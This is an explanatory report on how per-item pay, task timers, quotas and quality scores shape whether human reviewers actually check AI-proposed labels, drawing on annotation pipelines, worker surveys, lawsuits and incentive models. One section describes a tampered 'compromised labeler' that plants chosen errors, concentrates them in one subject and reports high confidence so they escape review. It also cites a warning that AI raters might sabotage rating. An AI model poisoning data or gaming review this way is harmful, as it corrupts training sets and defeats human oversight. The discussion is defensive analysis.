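# How Pay, Speed Targets and Quality Scores Affect Human Review of AI-Suggested Labels

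## How people review labels proposed by a machine

Data annotation means labeling material such as photographs, documents or chatbot answers so that a machine-learning model can learn from it. A person can do this from scratch, but increasingly a model proposes a label first. A person, called the *reviewer*, then sees the item with the model's label, or *pre-annotation*, already filled in, and approves, corrects or rejects it.

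Having people check a model's labels is attractive because it is faster than having them label from scratch. In *Affordance2Action* (2026), a robotics paper, drawing the outline of something in a photograph from scratch takes about 90 seconds, while reviewers took 4.5 seconds to check a single outline drawn by a model. Approving everything without looking is faster still. Paying by the item, setting time limits and quotas, or scoring reviewers on quality can each make approving a label more rewarding than checking it. It is hard to know how much this happens inside annotation companies, because most of the evidence comes from experiments with online crowdworkers and from related kinds of work.

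### From the model to the training set

The *developer*, the company building the AI system, pays a *vendor* to recruit, manage and pay reviewers, whose labels go back to the developer. The Nation (2025) described such an arrangement at Google, where raters employed through the contractor GlobalLogic support engineers on projects that include the Gemini chatbot. The article includes an estimate that Google relies on as many as 12,000 AI workers across seven to ten contractors, but the true number is not public. Rating a chatbot is a broader job than approving pre-annotations, but the case shows how intermediaries can separate the developer who wants good labels from the person deciding whether to check a label again.

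*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how a single item is labeled and reviewed. SAM 3 is a Meta model that finds every instance of a named thing in an image. Suppose the image is a street with several yellow school buses. One model proposes the phrase "yellow school bus", and another draws a mask, an outline filled in pixel by pixel, over each bus it finds. A reviewer accepts or rejects each mask. A second reviewer, who does only this kind of task, then checks whether the accepted masks cover every bus. If they do, the labels go straight into the final data; otherwise, someone adds the missing masks by hand.

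Meta's team collected 4.3 million image-and-phrase pairs this way, trained SAM 3 on them, and then used it to propose masks for the next round. They also used the reviewers' accept and reject decisions to train AI verifiers, which took over much of the checking and roughly doubled the operation's output. A careless approval in the first round could therefore add a bad mask to the training data and also train the AI verifiers to accept similar ones.

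### Where this kind of review happens

The routine is also used for data other than photographs. For *TAU-Bench* (2026), a collection of videos of unusual events, annotators accepted 880 of 1,454 machine-made object tracks without changes. *HiFi-UMI* (2026) applies the routine to recordings that teach robots to handle objects. Its reviewers spend most of their effort on labels that automatic checks have flagged or that the labeling model produced with low confidence. In *Affordance2Action*, reviewers accepted 76.6% of single-object masks unchanged.

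Acceptance rates like these are hard to interpret on their own. A rate of 76.6% could come from a good model with careful reviewers or from a worse model whose reviewers barely checked the labels.

Machine suggestions don't always make the work faster. When Carion and colleagues gave annotators machine-made starting points for video, the work took 40% longer, though people found 9% more objects. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had crowdworkers tag excerpts from community conversations with themes. Workers averaged 54 seconds per excerpt unaided and between 66 and 79 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4, though some of the added time may have come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Schroeder and colleagues note that workers might approve suggestions faster under a different pay structure.

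Chatbot training uses a different sort of label, the *preference label*, which records which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Developers use large numbers of these labels to train a reward model, a program that scores answers, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, assembled 40 million such pairs and trained reward models on a curated 26 million. People verified a comparatively small set under a written protocol. They could consult search engines and language models but could not leave the labeling entirely to a model. Language models then labeled further pairs using similar human-verified pairs as examples, so one human decision in such a pipeline can affect many machine labels. No people took part in the last and largest stage.

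Machine-made preference labels usually match what people would have chosen, but not always. *TaP* (2025) asked three PhD students to label pairs of Chinese-language answers, and agreement between people and language models ranged from nearly 80% to 90%. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) used machine preferences between corrections of ungrammatical sentences. Where human annotators reached a consensus, it matched the labels kept for training 77.4% of the time. These gaps leave reviewers plenty of errors to catch, though not every mismatch is a machine error, since the students in *TaP* agreed with one another only about 80% of the time.

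Reviewers also check whether what a chatbot said is true, a task where deferring to the machine can look sensible. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) built an AI fact-checker at Google DeepMind and tested it on sentences written by Gemini. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual crowdworkers without help. But on the sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the combined vote of several people. When workers saw the machine's reasoning and verdict on those harder sentences, they did worse than unaided workers wherever the machine was wrong. Workers who saw only the search results and quoted evidence did not.

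### Two ways to get it wrong

A reviewer can accept a wrong label or reject a correct one. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, named and measured both errors in an experiment with 2,784 crowdworkers. Each screen showed a table of greenhouse gas emissions from a company report, with a line such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions along a company's supply chain.) The worker had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the "AI" suggestions themselves, so they knew which ones were wrong.

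| | The pre-annotation is correct | The pre-annotation is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer approves it** | Right decision | Undercorrection |
| **Reviewer rejects it** | Overcorrection | Caught error |

The *undercorrection rate* is the share of wrong pre-annotations that the reviewer approves. The *overcorrection rate* is the share of correct pre-annotations that the reviewer rejects. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong pre-annotations that the reviewer flags, or one minus the undercorrection rate.

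How often people catch wrong suggestions and how often they change correct ones depend on the item as well as the person. Beck and colleagues planted errors, and workers caught 82% of the misspelled or invented numbers, about 77% of the figures copied from the wrong year or category, and only 31% of the errors that broke one of the task's definitions. Overcorrection was common on one table, where a correct suggestion looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with a technical distinction in emissions accounting. Only 21% of workers handled it properly.

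### How many errors get through

Suppose a model labels 10,000 items and gets 500 of them wrong. Reviewers who catch 70% of the errors leave 150 wrong labels in the dataset, while those who catch 20% leave 400. If reviewers also overcorrect 5% of the 9,500 good labels, they damage up to 475 of them.

| Reviewer | Wrong labels missed | Good labels damaged, at most | Wrong labels after review, at most |
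|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Catches 70%, overcorrects 5% | 150 | 475 | 625 |
| Catches 20%, overcorrects 5% | 400 | 475 | 875 |

The middle row is a little alarming. A reviewer who finds most of the machine's errors can still leave the data worse than it was, because good labels outnumber bad ones nineteen to one and a small rate of needless rejection falls on a very large pile. Let *e* be the share of pre-annotations that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *o* the overcorrection rate. If every caught error gets the right label and every rejected good label gets a wrong one, the share of wrong labels after review is

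*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*o*

and review improves the data only when *ec* is larger than (1 − *e*)*o*. In the example, a reviewer with a 70% catch rate has to keep overcorrection below about 3.7%.

The worst case is undercorrection, when a reviewer accepts a wrong label. No one checks the label again, so it enters the training set as approved by a person. In a pipeline like the one for SAM 3, where doubtful items go to someone else for correction, a needless rejection may only take that person a few minutes and leave the label unchanged.

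Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, mostly hides how many errors a reviewer catches and how many good labels they overcorrect. If 5% of the proposed labels are wrong, a reviewer who approves everything is right on 95% of items. One who catches 70% of the errors and overcorrects 5% of the good labels is right on 93.75%, and so appears to be the weaker worker.

### When someone has chosen the errors

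The errors discussed so far have been accidental, but someone can also tamper with a labeling model so that it produces wrong labels they have chosen. With such a model, called a *compromised labeler*, a low overall error rate is not very reassuring.

The same 500 wrong labels could all fall in one subject that makes up 600 of the 10,000 items. Ignoring overcorrection, a 20% catch rate would leave 400 wrong labels, which is 4% of the dataset and two thirds of the labels used to train the model on that subject. An auditor who draws 100 items at random from the finished data should expect to find about four wrong labels, and would have little reason to suspect that the errors are concentrated in one subject. Even a 70% catch rate would leave a quarter of the subject's labels wrong.

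Even ordinary models push labels in one direction. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work finding that the errors left by pre-annotation are more systematic than those people make when they label alone. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, a majority of unaided workers chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. When workers could see the suggestions, that rose to between 81% and 87%. The theme "Basing decisions on data" went from 4 cases in 200 excerpts to 19. Choosing themes is a matter of judgment, so the extra 15 cases aren't strictly errors, but a shift like this could suit someone who wanted to inflate a single category.

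An attacker could also choose to plant rule-based errors, since reviewers caught only 31% of them. Where reviewers mainly see labels the model was unsure about, a tampered model could keep most of its planted errors from being reviewed by reporting high confidence in them. *HiFi-UMI* has some defense against this because its reviewers also look into oddities in the overall distribution of the data. It records where each label came from and whether anyone reviewed it, which would at least help with the cleanup.

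All of this is inference from experiments with honest models and planted mistakes. Jain and colleagues come closest to discussing a dishonest model when they warn that future AI raters might learn to sabotage the rating process, so developers should not fully trust them until people have better ways to monitor them. That warning concerns a model acting on its own, but the reviewer would face the same problem.

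### Why a reviewer approves a wrong label

Records of wrong approvals don't show what caused them. The reviewer may be unable to see the error, as most workers were when a suggested emissions figure broke a definition they only half understood. The reviewer may have stopped paying attention, which is easy to do after a long run of labels that were nearly all correct. Or the reviewer may know they could find the error but not check because nobody pays them to.

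Lack of pay for checking differs from the other causes because it doesn't require any lapse by the reviewer. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) models a person who knows exactly how reliable the AI is and how reliable their own judgment is. Working out the answer independently takes effort, while accepting the AI's answer takes none. If both pay the same for a correct result, the person will sometimes gain by accepting the AI's answer even when their own would be more reliable, because the improvement isn't worth the effort. More training would not change that person's decision, and neither would a clearer screen unless it made checking easier.

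In a real workplace, reviewers can miss errors for several reasons at once. A task timer can leave a willing reviewer too little time to see an error, and poor pay presumably makes reviewers less attentive. Vendors can measure how often a reviewer misses errors by including gold items, whose correct labels they already know, but this doesn't show why the reviewer missed them. An experiment can help explain the misses by keeping the items and the screen the same, changing only what the reviewer earns for approving and for checking, and measuring whether the share of errors caught changes.

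## How annotation vendors pay and time their workers

Annotation vendors' pay rules differ most in what happens when a careful worker takes longer than expected. Few vendors publish their rules in full, so outsiders learn about them mostly from workers, journalists, unions and court cases. The workers who have spoken out mostly rate, write or fact-check chatbot answers, and hardly any approve labels that a model has already filled in. Their accounts are good evidence that vendors put people under time pressure, but nobody measured whether the pressure made workers miss more errors.

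### What happens when a task runs over

Suppose a vendor pays $15 an hour and expects a task to take five minutes. A worker at that speed earns $1.25 per task, so a vendor that pays by the item might offer a flat $1.25. The two methods pay different amounts only when a worker is faster or slower than five minutes per task.

| Pay rule | Worker takes 3 minutes | Worker takes 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
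| Per-item pay | $1.25 | $1.25 |
| Hourly pay | $0.75 | $2.50 |
| Hourly pay up to the task timer | $0.75 | $1.25 |
| Hourly pay, but nothing for overruns | $0.75 | $0 |

Scale AI, a large vendor, told the research organization SOMO that workers on its Remotasks platform are independent contractors paid by the task, and that it has safeguards to keep their earnings at or above the local minimum wage. Silva, in SOMO's report *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, adds that platforms of this kind pay only if the client approves the work, so a worker can finish a task and earn nothing.

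Outlier, another Scale AI platform, pays by the hour for labeling data, drafting test prompts and grading chatbot answers, according to Nieman Lab. But an hourly rate often comes with a limit on how many minutes count. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity, includes an account from a worker at the vendor Telus who checked whether YouTube videos broke the site's rules. The worker said that a video could last three hours but Telus allowed five minutes to check it, and that someone who took ten minutes would be paid for five. The worker was partly guessing at how the system calculates pay, so Telus's formula may be different.

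Some projects pay nothing for a task that runs over its time limit. A former Outlier worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that on some projects a task expired after an hour, and the worker lost the whole hour's pay. On another project, workers had two hours to get a chatbot to misbehave and earned nothing if they failed. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, which draws on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors, also describes platforms reducing pay for overtime.

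In a more recent case, the Turkish news site Bianet published the account of a communications expert it called Victoria in October 2026. She worked through a talent broker on a contract for a leading AI lab. Soon after she started, the client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and she lost her pay on any that ran over. The project's workforce also tripled, and other people claimed new tasks within seconds. Victoria went from 20 paid hours a week to a total of three over her last two weeks. This is one anonymous person's account, and Bianet did not name the platform, but it closely resembles the Outlier worker's.

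### Google's raters at GlobalLogic

The Guardian reported in September 2025 that the task timer for some of Google's raters at GlobalLogic had fallen from 30 minutes to 15. WIRED reported the same year that others had five minutes. A worker whom GlobalLogic hired through a staffing firm, Digitive, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that she checked facts all day with five minutes for each task, and that managers watched her handling time closely.

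These raters earn an hourly wage. In an employee-run survey attached to Alphabet Workers Union's *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter*, generalist raters averaged $17.47 an hour, and "super raters", who usually have advanced degrees, averaged $21.85. Working faster doesn't raise an hourly wage, so the pressure on these raters probably comes from fear of losing their jobs. Fraizer (2025) reported in the Nation article *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* that GlobalLogic laid off hundreds of workers in the first months of 2025. More than 200 contractors on Google's AI products said they lost their jobs without warning that August, according to HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* (2025), a summary of WIRED's reporting.

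Workers connected the layoffs to the time limits. One Digitive contractor called the average estimated time, the vendor's target for how long a task should take, "the almighty driver" of the work, especially after the layoffs. Another recalled a meeting where the man in charge of all the rating projects for Google warned workers to get their times down or lose their jobs, because the company had not yet secured the project.

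That warning suggests the pressure can start with the client. Silva notes that many vendors depend on a few large technology companies. When Google announced in 2024 that it was ending its contract with Appen, another vendor, it accounted for roughly 30% of Appen's revenue. A year earlier, Appen's US raters had won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google said it ended the contract to improve efficiency. A vendor that depends so heavily on one client has good reason to accept whatever time limit the client proposes, even though the client ends up with the bad labels.

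Google and GlobalLogic have said little publicly about these practices. Google told WIRED, as HR Grapevine reports, that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors are responsible for their employees' working conditions, and it gave Fraizer a similar answer. GlobalLogic declined to comment to either publication. Google did not explain in its replies how it or GlobalLogic decides how long a task should take.

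Raters were sometimes told to check quickly. In an interview cited by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic super rater, said that raters who didn't know something were supposed to ask Gemini and move on within about five minutes. He said the company wanted as many data points as possible and didn't want anyone spending an hour on independent research. Because the raters were checking Google's own AI, those who relied on Gemini would presumably miss any mistake it repeated.

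Popular Science's *Google's AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and 'scared'* quotes guidelines for rating Bard, the chatbot that became Gemini. In some cases, the guidelines told workers to rely on what they already knew or a quick web search, and that a rigorous fact check was unnecessary. In one training example, workers had to judge Bard's advice on doses of a blood pressure drug. It would be hard to accuse workers of cutting corners if they approved a wrong answer while following guidelines like these.

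### A survey of US data workers

The broadest evidence on these conditions in the United States comes from the survey in the same AWU-CWA and TechEquity report. The union announced the report on September 30 in *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025). The researchers surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize. Their median pay was $15 an hour, and their median paid week was 29 hours.

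Sixty-nine percent of respondents had to meet average estimated times, which work as a throughput quota. More than half of those workers said the times were often too short to complete a task accurately. That is at least 56 people, or just over a third of everyone surveyed.

More than 60% of respondents said they sometimes skipped a task or passed it to someone else because they had too little time, and 33% did so frequently every week. So a rushed worker doesn't always have to choose between approving a doubtful answer and losing money. How much this helps depends on whether the vendor lets workers pass tasks on. Google used to encourage Gemini raters to do so when an answer was outside their expertise, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood instead.

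TechEquity and AWU-CWA tested the questions for their *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey* on members of the Alphabet Workers Union, then posted the survey on social media and circulated it through worker networks. The introduction said that taking part was voluntary and that the results would support organizations working to build worker power. People with complaints, or with friends in the union, were probably more likely to fill it in. The results show that many workers at several large vendors find their time limits too short, but they can't show what share of all US data workers would agree.

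The survey also combined very different jobs, including search raters, writers and content moderators, and did not report separate results for people who check pre-annotations. Some of its numbers are inconsistent. The share of independent contractors is 19% in one place and 23% in another, and the report calls 31% "nearly a quarter". These errors don't affect the finding about task times, but they are a reason not to rely on small differences between the figures.

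### Unpaid waiting and lost access to work

An hourly rate is a poor guide to a worker's income if much of the day is unpaid. In the survey, 66% of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid anything for time when no tasks were available.

A worker at the survey's medians earns $435 for 29 paid hours. Three hours of unpaid waiting would lower the real rate from $15 to about $13.60 an hour, and eight hours would lower it to about $11.75. Only 22 respondents had calculated their own rate this way, and 73% of them believed it had fallen below the minimum wage for some period.

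Unpaid waiting isn't new. A Google Search rater in Oklahoma wrote in Fortune (2024) that she could spend hours of her day waiting for a task without pay, and that once she had one, she couldn't see whether more were queued. The median of 29 paid hours may reflect a company rule. Michigan Public (2023) reported that Appen did not let its Google raters work more than 29 hours a week, which made them ineligible for benefits such as health care and sick leave.

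Unpaid waiting could make people work faster or slower, depending on how they are paid. Hourly workers who finish early may return to an empty queue, so they have a reason to use all the time allowed. Workers paid per item have a strong reason to finish quickly and claim the next task before someone else does. None of the published accounts compares the two groups, so this is only an inference from how the rules work.

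Vendors also leave other time unpaid. In the survey, 53% of respondents earned nothing for the tests that qualify them for a project, and 26% earned nothing for training. A worker may have spent hours on these before the first paid task, and would lose the benefit of that time if they lost access to the platform.

Losing access is common enough for workers to fear it. In the survey, 31% of respondents said a vendor had suspended them, and 88% of that group received no pay during the suspension. One former Outlier worker was locked out for three months after an accusation of violating community guidelines, and got back in only when a manager intervened. The worker suspected that an automated system had flagged the account by mistake.

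### Higher rates on the same terms

Julián Posada, an assistant professor at Yale, has interviewed data workers, most of them in Venezuela, for six years. In the introduction to an interview with him, *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, Hendrix (2026) summarized his argument that gig-style terms are now spreading to doctors and lawyers. Posada made a similar argument in an essay for Rest of World on November 19, 2026.

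Infobae reports that the essay cites Outlier advertisements offering up to $180 an hour for US doctors to evaluate AI answers, up to $12.50 for work in Swahili in Tanzania and up to $7.50 for work in Tagalog in the Philippines. Cook's *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour* describes the Philippine and American jobs as the same work. That seems too strong, because the doctors' tasks include designing complex heart cases. Part of the pay gap presumably reflects their medical training. Actual earnings may also be much lower than these advertised maximums.

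The essay describes Outlier's terms, the closest thing in these accounts to a vendor's own published rules on pay. The terms allow Outlier to hold payments while it investigates a task. If it decides that a worker broke the rules, it can keep "some or all amounts accrued". It can also close an account without notice for any reason. Posada found the same provisions in the 2021 terms for Remotasks. The platform can withhold pay from a doctor on the same grounds as from an image labeler, though the doctor may earn many times more.

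Some of Posada's older cases are closer to routine data annotation. Rogelio, a former computer science teacher in Venezuela, started labeling after his 13-year-old son discovered that the platforms Hive and Remotasks paid people to label images of cars and streets. The boy earned 18 cents for a few hours of work, and Rogelio earned just over $2 on his first day. On their best day, in December 2020, they earned $20 from a task that involved marking objects in people's homes. When that task disappeared in early 2021, their earnings fell below the $5 a week Hive required for a payout.

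Terms seem to be tightening for better-paid workers too. Posada cites the journalist Josh Dzieza, who interviewed more than 30 platform workers. Almost all described rising demands, less time for each task and falling pay. A designer who labeled videos for Meta earned $21 an hour until her project ended. Days later, the same work reappeared under another name at $16. But in a Verge feature excerpted by Longreads, Dzieza writes that workers can make decent money if they work fast, get lucky and meet each platform's mysterious productivity metrics.

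### Lawsuits over unpaid time

Several of these pay rules have ended up in court, usually in disputes over whether the workers are really independent contractors. Independent contractors in the United States have no legal right to a minimum wage or overtime pay, so a vendor can more easily leave overruns and waiting time unpaid.

In *McKinney v. Scale AI*, a San Francisco case, Scale AI and its co-defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over unpaid wages and expenses. Bianet reports that the claims also covered unpaid time in task queues. The defendants deny breaking the law and say the workers were independent contractors. The court preliminarily approved the settlement and scheduled a final hearing for October 30, 2026, but Infobae reports that the judge had not ruled by November 17. Up to about $4.2 million of the total could go to lawyers' fees.

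*White v. Mercor*, in Texas, is at an earlier stage. The plaintiffs accuse Mercor, which recruits professionals to train AI models, of misclassifying lawyers, doctors and engineers as contractors. They allege that Mercor sets these workers' rates, controls their hours, monitors their screens and deducted hours before paying them. On November 12, the court ruled on Mercor's request for individual arbitration and on a motion to dismiss, but the text of the ruling was not public four days later. Surge AI, which runs the platform DataAnnotation, also faces class-action claims of wage theft and misclassification. None of these cases has yet produced a public finding that a vendor's pay rules were illegal or that they harmed the quality of the labels.

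### What reviewing pays

Pay rates for checking other people's work, or a machine's, are much harder to find than rates for producing it. One figure comes from circe's essay *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, about a friend who wrote mathematics problems for Outlier. Other mathematicians on the platform had to approve each problem and its answer. Writing problems paid the advertised $50 an hour, but half of the tasks Outlier assigned were reviews of other people's problems, which paid $25 an hour.

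In a letter to GlobalLogic and Google, GlobalLogic's raters say that workers have turned down roles such as editor and reviewer because the roles don't pay enough to be worth taking. In the raters' survey, 70% of the workers who had been promoted got no raise with the promotion.

Tahlia Kirk, a technical writer who works on Google projects for the consulting company Accenture, has a job closer to correcting pre-annotations. She told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that her team has to fix every error an AI writing tool introduces before the text reaches the client. When the client complains about an error, the writers search the version history to prove that it came from the tool, which she said felt like a quarter of their day. Kirk didn't say whether the writers earned anything for the extra checking.

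None of these accounts includes a per-item rate for approving a pre-annotation or information on whether correcting one pays more. Without both rates, nobody outside a vendor can calculate how much pay a reviewer loses by stopping to check.

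## Why approving can pay better than checking

Vendors rarely publish what they pay for review, so the easiest way to see what checking costs a reviewer is to work through a model and an invented example. Holstein and colleagues adapted the model from *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020), which was about training AI systems that work well with people. They used the same reasoning to ask how rewards affect a person's willingness to follow AI advice.

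### The acceptance rule

In the model, an AI proposes an answer, and a person either accepts it or works out their own. The choice depends on five quantities:

- P_AI is the probability that the AI's answer is correct.
- P_H is the probability that the person's own answer would be correct.
- γ (gamma) is the reward for a correct final answer.
- β (beta) is the penalty for a wrong one.
- λ (lambda) is the cost of working out an answer, including time and mental effort.

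Someone who accepts the AI's answer earns γ if it is right and loses β if it is wrong, so the expected payoff is

P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β

Someone who works out their own answer faces the same reward and penalty, but with their own accuracy, and also pays the cost of the effort:

P_H × γ − (1 − P_H) × β − λ

A person who wants the higher expected payoff accepts when the payoff from accepting is at least as large as the payoff from doing the work. Both expressions contain −β, which cancels, leaving P_AI × (γ + β) ≥ P_H × (γ + β) − λ. Dividing by γ + β gives the rule:

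**P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)**

If checking took no effort, the person would accept the AI's advice only when the AI was at least as reliable as they were. Any effort lowers the reliability they require, so even a perfectly informed person will sometimes take advice that is worse than their own judgment.

Suppose a reviewer earns 8 cents for a correct answer, loses 2 cents for a wrong one, and values the effort of working out the answer at 2 cents. The reviewer is right 90% of the time when working it out, and the AI is right 75% of the time. Accepting the AI's label is worth 5.5 cents on average, and working out the answer is worth 5 cents after subtracting the effort. So the reviewer accepts, and submits about 25 wrong answers per 100 items instead of 10. With these payoffs, the reviewer will accept any label that is at least 70% likely to be right. If the penalty rises to 12 cents, this threshold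 rises to 80% and the reviewer works out the answer.

Bansal and colleagues use a more extreme case, in which the person is never wrong when they work out the answer themselves. The penalty for a mistake equals the reward for a correct answer, and working out the answer subtracts half that amount from the payoff. This person will still accept any AI answer that has at least a 75% chance of being right.

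The sum γ + β is the difference between what a right answer and a wrong answer earn. If the vendor pays the same 10 cents for every completed item, that difference is zero. The model leaves out this extreme case because it assumes a real penalty. Under such a scheme, checking earns the same 10 cents as approving but takes more effort. However bad the machine is, checking never leaves the reviewer better off unless the vendor sometimes rejects bad work or drops the people who submit it.

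Reviewing a pre-annotation also differs from the choice in the model because a reviewer usually compares the machine's label with the item instead of labeling the item from scratch. P_H is then the chance that the label is right after the check. That chance isn't always higher than the chance that the machine's label was right to begin with. For example, the earlier reviewer caught 70% of the errors but changed too many correct labels to wrong ones. If that reviewer can't tell which labels are doubtful, they should approve everything, even if checking takes no time or effort.

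### An hour of reviewing

For a reviewer paid per item, most of λ may be the money they could have earned on other items. Suppose it takes 10 seconds to open an item and approve the label, or 60 seconds to check it properly. Correcting a wrong label takes another 60 seconds. Five percent of the labels are wrong, a proper check always finds the error, and there is always another item waiting. The vendor pays $0.10 per item.

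A reviewer who approves everything finishes 360 items in an hour and earns $36, but lets through about 18 wrong labels. One who checks everything catches all the wrong labels but needs an average of 63 seconds per item, so they finish about 57 items and earn about $5.71, which is 84% less.

Checking even one label in ten cuts a reviewer's pay to about $23.50 an hour, roughly a third less than a reviewer who checks none. A 10-second approval earns 10 cents, so each second is worth a cent. A check takes 53 seconds longer than an approval on average, so the reviewer gives up 53 cents of other work to check a 10-cent item. Any penalty or bounty would have to make up for that loss.

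A vendor probably wouldn't keep paying $36 an hour for this. It might notice the speed and cut the rate to 3 cents, but then the fast reviewer would earn $10.80 an hour and the careful one $1.71. Doubling the original rate wouldn't fix the problem either, because approving everything pays 6.3 times as much as checking everything at any flat rate.

Other pay rules change the result. Suppose the vendor sets a quota of 100 items an hour, or an average of 36 seconds per item. A reviewer who checks a share *x* of the items spends an average of 10 + 53*x* seconds on each one, so even without breaks they can check at most 49% of items and still meet the quota. If they choose which items to check at random, two or three of the five wrong labels in each hundred will get through. The limit on checking applies even to reviewers who don't care about money, though they can catch more errors by checking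 the labels that look doubtful.

Now suppose the vendor pays $10 an hour but counts at most 36 seconds per item. A 60-second check then includes 24 unpaid seconds, and a correction raises the unpaid time to 84 seconds. A task timer like this is less flexible than a quota, which lets a reviewer save time on easy items and use it on a hard one. Under the timer, finishing an easy item in 10 seconds adds no paid time for the next.

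| Pay rule | Hourly earnings from approving everything | Hourly earnings from checking everything |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 per item | $36.00 | $5.71 |
| $10 an hour, at most 36 seconds paid per item | $10.00 | $5.71 |
| $10 an hour, quota of 100 items | $10.00 | $10.00, but 43 items short |
| $10 an hour, no cap or quota | $10.00 | $10.00 |

The careful reviewer earns $5.71 under both per-item pay and capped hourly pay because the 36-second cap, at $10 an hour, comes to 10 cents an item, the same as the per-item rate. Someone who goes over the cap on every item is effectively paid per item.

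Hourly pay without a cap or quota removes the financial reason to skip checks. Checking still takes effort, so λ is smaller but still above zero, and a tired reviewer may approve a label in 10 seconds and sit idle for the next 50. Hourly pay is also expensive for the vendor. At $10 an hour, each fully checked label costs about 17.5 cents, compared with less than 3 cents for one approved on sight. A vendor that has promised its client a low price per label will be tempted to bring the quota back.

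### Paying for what is easy to count

A vendor can easily count finished items, but finding out whether a reviewer really looked at each one would require redoing much of the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied this kind of job, where a worker divides attention among several duties and the employer can measure only some of them. In simpler models with one duty, stronger incentives only increase the amount of work, but with several duties they also shift the worker's attention toward whatever the employer rewards.

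Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a contractor remodeling a house. The homeowner can easily tell whether the work finished on time, but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. They assume that the contractor will do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee and doesn't mind how it is divided between speed and care. If the homeowner adds a bonus for finishing on time, the contractor earns more by putting all of that work into speed. They also assume that the job is worthless if done without any care, so the best contract of this type has a fixed fee and no bonus, even though the homeowner values speed.

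In annotation, the item count is like the finishing date and checking is like attention to detail. The extreme conclusion doesn't fully carry over, because unchecked labels still have some value. In the invented example, 95% of them are right. So a vendor might reasonably pay something per item and accept some missed errors. But a higher rate gives reviewers a stronger reason to spend less time on each check.

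This depends on effort spent on quantity competing with effort spent on quality. If effort on one made the other easier, a reward for quantity could improve quality too. For instance, a reviewer who learns the labeling rules thoroughly might become both faster and more accurate over a long project. But within a single hour, if each check takes a fixed time, the two compete.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employer who can't reward care directly can still encourage it by rewarding speed less. They also find that it helps to put easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. A vendor could pay some workers per item to draw new outlines, where a missing outline is obvious, and pay others by the hour to check machine-drawn outlines. The checkers would then have no per-item work to hurry back to.

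### Experiments in factories and data entry

Factory work provides some of the clearest evidence that paying for quantity can reduce quality. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2015) reports an experiment with 126 workers at five firms in Fujian, China, who made GPS devices, alarms and clocks. The firms inspected quality only lightly and couldn't trace defects to individual workers. Without telling the workers, the researchers hired inspectors who could trace them. They then offered output bonuses worth about 40% of base pay.

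Under the bonus, output rose by 16.2% and the defect rate rose by 72.4% relative to its usual level. Nearly all of the change came from workers whose normal pay was a flat hourly wage. Their output rose by 29% and their defect rate by 97%. Workers who already earned per-item pay produced only 3.7% more, and their defect rate did not rise by a statistically significant amount. Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) reported the same difference in the published version of the study.

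Hong and colleagues suggest that workers in the second group were already close to their limits before the bonus. These workers may already have been giving up some quality for speed, so their result doesn't show that per-item pay is harmless. For annotation, the more worrying change would be a vendor moving reviewers from hourly to per-item pay, because that is closer to what happened to the workers on flat wages.

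Other studies have found little or no loss of quality. Hong and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by two of the same researchers in one of the same factories. Managers could observe the quality of the tasks studied, and a bonus for quantity did it no measurable harm. They also describe a study of windshield installers who were paid per item but had to redo faulty work at their own cost. This penalized careless work, even though the basic rate rewarded speed.

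Hong and colleagues report that an experiment by Al-Ubaydli and coauthors found higher-quality work under a per-item rate than under a flat wage. The published article, *Carrots That Look Like Sticks* (Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues, 2015), describes the evidence on whether workers neglect unrewarded quality as mixed, which seems fair. A per-item rate gives workers a reason to hurry, but the rest of the job can give them stronger reasons to be careful.

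Data entry is closer to annotation than clockmaking is. For *The Consequences of a Piece Rate on Quantity and Quality*, Heywood, Siebert and Wei (2013) had 60 students in Shenzhen type in survey questionnaires during a four-week internship, which 59 finished. Another firm had already entered and checked the same data, so a computer could count almost every mistake. A random draw put the students in a morning shift, where managers checked half of the workers each day, or an afternoon shift, where managers checked a tenth. The students didn't know that the checking rates differed.

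For the first seven working days of the experiment, everyone earned 50 yuan a day. Managers reprimanded workers when they found mistakes but didn't reduce their pay. After those seven days, the students earned 1.2 yuan per questionnaire, minus a fine for errors if a manager checked their work that day. Someone who completed 50 questionnaires a day with a 4% error rate would earn 60 yuan before fines, and could expect to lose about 0.36 yuan of that in the afternoon shift and 1.80 yuan in the morning shift.

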